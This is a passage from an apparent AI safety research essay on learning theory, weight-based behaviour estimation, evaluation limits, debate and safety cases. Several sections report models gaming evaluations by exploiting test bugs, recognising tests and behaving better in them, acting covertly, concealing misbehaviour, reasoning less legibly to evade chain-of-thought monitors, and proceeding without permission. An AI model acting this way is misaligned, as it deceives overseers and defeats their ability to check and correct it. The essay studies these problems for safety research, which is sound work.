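A better measure is the *learning coefficient*, *λ*, which is low when the weights can vary a lot around a solution without raising the loss (average error) much. In a region of possible weight settings whose lowest loss is *L*, the volume of settings whose loss is within a small amount *ε* of *L* shrinks roughly like *ε* raised to the power *λ* as *ε* decreases.

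With a single weight *w* and loss *w*², the settings with loss within *ε* of the minimum lie between −√*ε* and √*ε*. Their volume is 2*ε*^(1/2), so *λ* is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, which is flatter near zero, *λ* is 1/4, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to *λ*. In an ordinary statistical model where the data determine all *d* weights, *λ* is *d*/2. Twice *λ* is therefore a rough count of the weights that matter.

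Now suppose a learner sees *n* examples and gives each setting of the weights a credibility proportional to e^(−*n* × loss), as Bayesian statistics prescribes if all settings were equally plausible at the start. Only settings within about 1/*n* of the lowest loss keep much credibility, and their volume is proportional to *n*^(−*λ*). The total credibility of the region is then about e^(−*nL*) × *n*^(−*λ*). Taking the negative logarithm gives the region's *free energy*:

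*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

The learner settles in the region with the lowest free energy. Errors (*L*) and complexity (*λ*) both raise the free energy, but the error term grows much faster as data accumulate. Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a *λ* that is 10 higher. The learner stays with the simple solution until about 9,100 examples, when 0.01*n* exceeds 10 log *n*, and then switches to the complicated one. If real training works similarly, new structures should appear in fairly sudden stages, each more complex than the last, and *λ* should jump at each transition.

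Nobody can calculate *λ* exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it. They start from the trained weights and make many small random changes that keep the weights nearby and favour low loss. Then they measure how far the loss rises on average:

estimate of *λ* = (*n* / log *n*) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

With a million examples and an average rise of 0.01, the estimate is about 720. Such a network might have millions of weights, but it would be about as complicated as an ordinary statistical model with 1,440 weights.

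Edmund Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on linear networks with up to 100 million weights and found good agreement with the correct values, which are known for these networks because they are much simpler than a language model. In a language model with about 3 million weights, changes in the estimate helped researchers identify stages of learning. The network first learned which words tend to follow each other, then learned longer phrases, and finally formed a circuit that continues repeated patterns. Researchers have since applied the method to open models with billions of weights, but they have no known correct values to compare those estimates with.

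The theory has two important gaps. First, developers train networks by gradient descent, which does not behave exactly like the Bayesian learner in the formula. Second, *λ* measures how complex a structure is, not what it does, so a jump might mean that a model has learned long division or that it has learned to deceive. An interpretability researcher would still have to find out which, but could use the theory to decide when and where to look, which would save a great deal of work in a training run that lasts months.

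### Estimating behaviour from weights

ARC counts an explanation as good, whether or not a person understands it, if a fixed procedure can use it to predict a network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling random inputs does with the same amount of computation.

A small example shows how the method could work and where it could go wrong. Suppose a network has 150 inputs, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Unit A adds up inputs 1 to 100 and multiplies the sum by 0.1, and unit B does the same with inputs 51 to 150. Each unit fires if its result exceeds 3.09, which happens about once in 1,000 tries. The network fails catastrophically when both units fire.

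If the two units were independent, failures would occur once in a million tries. But the weights show that the units share 50 inputs. Multiplying their weights on each shared input and adding the results gives a correlation of 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The standard formula for two correlated normal variables then gives a failure rate of about one in 18,000, or 54 times the first estimate. A tester would need almost 2 million random inputs to measure this rate to within 10 percent, whereas calculating it from the weights takes a few dozen multiplications and that formula.

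The procedure therefore starts by assuming that parts of the network are unrelated, then corrects the estimate for each relationship it finds. The list of these relationships is the explanation. If the list is incomplete, the estimate can be badly wrong in the dangerous direction, as the first answer of one in a million was.

Deeper networks are much harder. After one layer the values no longer follow a normal distribution, so correlations between pairs are not enough to describe them. A layer with 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs and 170 billion groups of three, and a method that tracked them all would need more compute than sampling.

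ARC has had its clearest success with wide networks whose weights are random. Its researchers can estimate the average output of such a network with less computation than sampling needs for the same accuracy, and the method does particularly well on rare events. A trained network is harder because training creates the kind of relationships that the default assumption leaves out. Early in 2026, ARC published a collection of very small networks trained on simple tasks. The largest one its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had worked hard on another with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest number in a list of ten, but had not fully understood it.

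Gemma 2 9B has about 20 million times as many weights as that 432-weight network. This ratio may overstate the remaining difficulty, since a general method could work on large networks as soon as it worked on small ones, and adding more units sometimes makes averages easier to predict. Still, researchers who cannot yet explain the small network are unlikely to certify a frontier model within three years unless AI systems speed up the work a lot. AI systems might do so, because the task has a clear measure of success, which makes it easier to automate than most theoretical research.

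### Why this plateau makes theory more urgent

A plateau in interpretability raises the chance that empirical methods alone will fall short. If that chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example and the time available stays at three years, theory delivers 0.8 percent of its potential benefit instead of 0.5 percent. A project that starts a year late still loses all of that benefit, so usefulness and urgency both rise by 60 percent.

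Theories of neural networks gain the most value in this scenario. Even if agent foundations produced a perfect definition of corrigibility, developers would still have to determine whether a particular network satisfied it, and that step has stalled. A definition would help them decide what to look for, so work on agent foundations would keep some of its value, but it could not replace knowledge about networks. Debate could also become more useful, because judges evaluate what a model says without reading its internals.

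Theorists would also have better conditions than in most other stalls. They could still test their ideas, using sampling to check an estimate of a failure rate or training a small network to check a prediction about training. Neither check depends on the interpretability methods that have stopped working. Interpretability researchers who moved into theory would bring experience with networks, and mathematicians could work from the field's negative results. Resolution, which researchers from Timaeus helped to launch, already combines the two kinds of expertise.

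### If networks have no simple structure

Interpretability may also have stalled because there is no simple structure to find, in which case theorists who look for one will stall too. Google DeepMind's overall impression is that networks contain some legible structure that shows the main factors behind their behaviour, along with a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Its successes came from the legible part, and it sees little progress on the rest. The discovery that a small part of a model's activity carries much of its deliberate reasoning fits this impression well.

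A complete explanation of a network that has memorised a billion unrelated facts cannot be much shorter than a list of those facts. But safety may not require one. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, because their irregular motions average out. ARC's method similarly treats the messy part of a network as if it were random. ARC also relies on an unproven conjecture, roughly that if a network has a property that would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance, there is a fairly short reason for it that a computer could check.

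The comparison with a gas fails if the remainder is not random in the respect that matters. Nothing coordinates the molecules in a gas, but training might reward a network for a harmful habit made up of thousands of small rules, each of which looks like noise. The conjecture implies that such a habit would have an explanation that a computer could check, but not that anyone could find it in a reasonable time.

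Singular learning theory is somewhat less exposed to this problem, because a model's learning coefficient, *λ*, exists whether or not anyone can describe the structure behind it. If *λ* were very large for every capable model, that would be evidence against short explanations of those models.

Researchers can test the pessimistic view on small networks, where they can rule out many other reasons for failure. If well-supported teams still could not explain networks of a few hundred weights after several more years, explaining frontier models would look very unlikely. A proof that some networks have no usable explanation would be even more valuable, because developers would then know that they could not get assurances by inspecting such networks after training. They would have to design systems that are easier to verify, or rely on supervising what the systems do.

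## A plateau in evaluation

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In this scenario, models keep improving and researchers can run as many tests as they like, but the results become less and less useful for predicting how a model will behave in use. This would hurt more than a plateau in interpretability, because most other empirical methods rely on evaluation. For example, researchers need a test of honesty to find out whether training a model to be honest worked, or whether a signal they found inside the network detects lies.

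### What a clean result establishes

A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent tests can still conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. A model that failed at a rate of 3/*n* would pass every test about 5 percent of the time, because the natural log of 0.05 is about −3.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but 30,000 would be tolerable if the failures were spelling mistakes and intolerable if an agent were deleting a company's records.

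The bound also assumes that each test is an independent draw from the situations the model will encounter in use. Testers often break this assumption by writing many variants of one prompt. If 10,000 tests come from 100 templates, and the model responds the same way to every variant of a template, the tester has only 100 independent results and the bound is 3 percent.

Real use can also differ from testing. Suppose a model mishandles one in 100 requests to clean up old files, and such requests make up one in 1,000 tests but one in 20 real uses. The failure rate in testing is one in 100,000, so the model has a 90 percent chance of passing all 10,000 tests. In real use, the failure rate is one in 2,000, or 50,000 failures a day, which is above the supposed limit of 30,000.

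Evaluation is harder when the model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises a fraction *r* of them and always behaves well in those. Then only the other (1 − *r*)*n* tests count, and the bound becomes 3/((1 − *r*)*n*).

| Share of tests the model recognises | Failures a day that 10,000 clean tests still allow |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 20.6 percent | 38,000 |
| 90 percent | 300,000 |
| 99 percent | 3 million |
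| 100 percent | No limit |

More testing can make up for a moderate *r*, the share of tests that the model recognises as tests. If *r* is 90 percent, the tester needs ten times as many tests. If it is 100 percent, no number of tests helps, and evaluation has plateaued completely. This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the model recognises tests at random. If it recognises exactly the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, a clean result is worthless even when *r* is small.

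### Evaluation awareness

Some of the clearest measurements come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study of scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reports that covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

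The models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. According to the LessWrong summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the rate rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini. In a separate run, OpenAI trained a model for capabilities, with no safety training, and the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The researchers then edited the models' reasoning to add or remove remarks such as "This might be an alignment test". This changed how often the models acted covertly, so recognising a test affects behaviour.

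Stated recognition can't explain most of the improvement, though. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in all of the 4.5 percent of tests it said it recognised, that would account for only 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall. These figures don't measure how often a model recognised a test without saying so.

The 20.6 percent figure comes from a single run and was more than a year old by the end of 2026. It is still worrying because the run was meant to improve capabilities, and the model became better at recognising tests anyway. Models may also learn about tests from what people publish. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. The models' scores may therefore have overstated their safety.

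### Three time horizons for one model

A test can also stop being informative because nobody knows how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. It counted as cheating any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a disallowed method.

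| How METR counts cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. More attempts at the same tasks would narrow the intervals without showing which rule is right, because that depends partly on the purpose of the measurement. A successful exploit is a sign of ability to someone worried about what the model could break into, but a company that wants honest software work should count it as a failure. METR had to rely on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far more capable than other models.

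The evaluation also showed that better results will be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol's faults, which included concealing misbehaviour, were fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported them. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that new training made a model honest and a 20 percent chance that it taught the model to hide its faults. A test that finds no faults is equally likely in both cases, so it should not change the developer's estimates. METR adds that ordinary testing before release cannot tell these cases apart, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

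### Written reasoning that reveals less

Developers use monitors, often other AI models, to check a reasoning model's written steps, or *chain of thought*, for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can detect problems this way. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that monitorability had decreased since Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

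OpenAI's evidence that Astra could avoid detection came largely from tests in which researchers told it to try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning in innocent-looking text. It also found Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

The two findings are hard to separate, because the number of flags is the amount of misbehaviour multiplied by the share that monitors detect. If monitors caught 80 percent of cases for both models, misbehaviour halved, but if they caught 80 percent for Sol and 40 percent for Astra, misbehaviour didn't change. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely during ordinary coding, so much of the improvement is probably real, but the flags alone aren't enough to confirm it.

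The trend could continue for technical reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. Its leaders later proposed that the first shared threshold for slowing development should prioritise monitorability, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

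### Strained, but still useful

Evaluation had not plateaued by the end of 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and used them to improve the model before restoring limited access. Alignment tests were still useful enough to affect release decisions in September, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse on them than its predecessor. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive about its own actions and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

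The July case is less comforting than the September one, because the tests improved only after the model had misbehaved in use. Improving tests after a failure works as long as the first failure of each kind is minor. In October, the AI Security Institute judged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that capabilities had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems.

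In a plateau, by contrast, developers would keep writing new tests, but the share of serious incidents that those tests had missed would stay the same or grow. Scores would depend more on scoring rules than on which model was being tested. A particularly bad sign would be monitors raising fewer flags while users and outside companies reported as many incidents as before.

### Debate

Testers also need to know whether an answer is right, which becomes difficult once a model's work is beyond them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a solution in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, which can include attacks on each other's claims. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The judge only has to follow the dispute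 down to a point small enough to check, rather than solve the problem.

The main theorem concerns an idealised judge who can do only a modest amount of calculation. With one debater, she can check answers to problems in the class NP, which, like Sudoku puzzles, may be hard to solve but are easy to verify. With two debaters who both play perfectly, she can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Nearly all complexity theorists think PSPACE is much larger than NP.

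A typical PSPACE question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of 100 yes-or-no moves. There are about 10³⁰ ways to play, far too many for the judge to examine. But if one debater claims that the first player can force a win and the other denies it, they can play the game against each other. The judge looks at one finished game of 100 moves, and if both sides played perfectly, the winner was right.

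Real debaters don't play perfectly, and by the end of 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano had described how this could ruin the method. They called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. She divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong, since a quick calculation can show that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. But under the rules he has to say which range contains one. Alice then splits that range into ten more, and so on. Neither of them knows the number's factors, so Bob has to guess each time. He will almost certainly end up at a range with no factor in it and lose the debate.

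Here Bob could show the judge his calculation, but in a dispute about whether a plan is dangerous, he might have only a well-trained hunch. Letting him win whenever he insists there is a flaw somewhere would not help, because a dishonest Bob could then defeat any long argument, including a valid one.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a repair in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob now estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low, which amounts to betting against him at his own odds. In the example, Bob gives each range a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks a range at random and says his estimate is too low, she wins a small amount nine times in ten and loses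 nine times as much one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. To beat him, she would have to know more about the parts than he does, which Bob can prevent with about as much computing power as she has.

The protocol assumes that when Alice's claim is true, she has a *stable* argument for it, one whose conclusion survives small errors in Bob's estimates. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold isn't stable. If the steps are independent and each is 99.99 percent likely, the whole chain is about 90 percent likely. At 99.9 percent per step, it is only about 37 percent likely. Bob could therefore defeat a true claim by lowering every estimate by less than a thousandth, too small a change for Alice to gain much by challenging any one of them. The same errors would hardly affect an argument that rests on many separate pieces of evidence and needs only most of them to be right. Nobody knows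 how many important questions have stable arguments.

The theorem also assumes that the judge is right about the simplest claims, and it doesn't show that training would find the honest strategy. Experiments on these points have had mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a naive baseline. When the judge was a weaker model with the same information as the debaters, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

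If debate did work, it could partly avoid the problem of evaluation awareness. A developer could choose 1 percent of real uses at random and have a debate about each result. At 100 million uses a day, if a day's debates detected no failures, the developer could infer a failure rate of at most about 3 in a million, or 300 failures a day. The model couldn't behave differently in the tests, because the developer would select them from real work it had already done. This method suits only failures that people can survive and correct, because it would detect a catastrophic failure only after it happened.

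### Where a proof would fit in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

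The easiest argument that a model is safe is that it isn't capable of serious harm. METR made this argument when it concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI can no longer make it about Astra and cyberattacks, since it rates the model's cyber capability as Critical. It has to argue instead that the model won't misuse its abilities or that safeguards will stop it, and both arguments depend on tests that are becoming harder to rely on.

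OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases cover only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and monitor agents live. They should also track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

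Nearly all the evidence these guidelines call for would come from tests and monitoring. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how a proof could provide part of the evidence. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument rests on four claims, which would need different kinds of support.

| Claim | Likely support |
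|---|---|
| Training has made the agent good at debate | Experiments |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | A proof, with experiments to support its assumptions |
| The agent stays honest in use | Continued training and random checks, perhaps with help from learning theory |
| The company can tolerate some errors | Limits on what the agent may do |

Such a proof would belong in the part of OpenAI's guidelines on grading tasks, as a reason to believe that training rewards honest work. Theory could also help set the threshold for test recognition. If recognition is random, keeping the recognition rate *r* below 50 percent ensures that the failure rate compatible with clean test results is at most twice what it appears to be.

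A proof might also help when safeguards are combined. OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards so that others can help if one fails. If a sandbox fails once in 1,000 attempts and a monitor misses one escape in 100, an escape goes unnoticed once in 100,000 attempts, provided the failures are independent. If the same skill defeats both, an escape could go unnoticed as often as once in 1,000 attempts. A proof that the sandbox software cannot permit a certain action would hold however skilled the model was, as long as the hardware worked as specified.

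Critics doubt that anyone can fill in the rest of the argument. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, writes that nobody knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects companies under commercial pressure to produce confusing arguments and carry on with a stamp of approval. He proposes slowing development now while researchers build a science of risk assessment. A proof could make this problem worse, since an official may trust a theorem more than its assumptions justify. Each assumption should therefore appear in the safety case as a claim with its own evidence.

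Safety engineers begin a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. According to Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, this is straightforward for a braking system but much harder for an agent that can write its own tools, start other agents and take on almost any task. Long argues that agent foundations researchers already study these problems. Their work could help to state what a safety case should prove, though it may take much longer than companies will wait.

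### When a proof of impossibility would settle the matter

Theorists might also prove that better tests cannot exist. The plateau would then be permanent, and developers could stop waiting for evaluation to improve. Großmann collects several recent results of this kind, which depend heavily on their assumptions.

Agarwal (2026) shows that no general procedure can decide whether an AI system has a given non-trivial alignment property on all inputs, if the system's architecture can run any program. For simpler feed-forward networks the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Both results are about the worst case. Programmers often prove that a particular program will eventually stop, even though no procedure can decide this for every program. Similarly, a developer needs a guarantee for only one model and can choose a design that makes that guarantee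 easier to prove.

A real model with limits on memory and input length has only finitely many inputs, so the first result doesn't strictly apply to it. But a tester still couldn't try them all, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token inputs.

Ball and colleagues (2026) construct language models for which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof rules out an efficient filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that the models companies train are like the constructed ones.

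Agarwal's other result, which is harder to get around, is that finite observations cannot generally certify a property over an unlimited range of inputs. For any list of tests, there could be two models that pass them all but behave differently on other inputs. But this assumes that the tester knows only the model's behaviour. Someone who can estimate failures from the weights, or who has a theory of which structures training produces, may be able to rule out one of the two models. The result therefore supports theoretical research more than it counts against alignment.

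Großmann acknowledges that worst-case results don't rule out success in restricted settings. He still thinks they are the right standard for general guarantees, and he concludes that alignment isn't solvable in general. That conclusion seems too strong as a guide to research, because nobody needs a method that works on every conceivable system. He is more convincing when he argues that rare failures add up over millions of uses and that an AI that copies itself could spread a single failure. He also points out that the main alternative, guaranteed-safe AI, offers guarantees only as good as its model of the world.

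A proof that the plateau is permanent would have to cover the networks that training actually produces and every test a developer could feasibly run, including tests that use the weights. None of the results described here does that. If someone found such a proof, the sensible response would be to stop making models more capable or to build a kind of system that the proof did not cover.

### Urgent theory with fewer ways to check it

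Models keep improving in this scenario, so theorists gain no time and may even lose some. Several of OpenAI's halts in 2026 followed incidents its staff could see or tests a model had failed. If such warnings become rarer while the danger grows, developers will have fewer reasons to stop.

If the chance that empirical methods alone fall short is 0.9 in the worked example, up from 0.8 in the interpretability plateau, theory delivers 0.9 percent of its potential benefit with three years available. Starting a year late loses all of that benefit. By this measure, theory is more urgent in an evaluation plateau than in any other scenario.

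The gain is fragile, because theorists need evaluation too. If they can't check whether supposedly honest debaters are honest, the chance that their theory fits real systems might fall from 0.4 to 0.3, lowering the benefit to about 0.7 percent. Safety cases could more than make up for this. If a company had to produce a convincing argument before it could continue training, the chance that it would use the theory might rise from 0.25 to 0.4, raising the benefit to about 1.1 percent. Whether auditors insist on good arguments may therefore matter as much to theorists as their own progress.

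Theorists can still run some reliable tests if they choose their subjects carefully. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only about a million possible input combinations, so a researcher can try them all and learn its exact failure rate. Debates about questions with known answers will also remain informative for some time, as long as the debaters have no reason to treat these questions differently from real disputes. Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and see whether a method finds it. Apollo Research and OpenAI did something similar when they trained a version of o4-mini to covertly sabotage another model, then tested whether their anti-scheming training suppressed the behaviour.

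None of these tests can show that a theory holds for a frontier model that can detect when people are watching. Theorists should therefore run the tests they can on frontier models while those models' faults are still fairly easy to observe. For debate, they should find out whether training produces honest debaters before spending more time on proofs.
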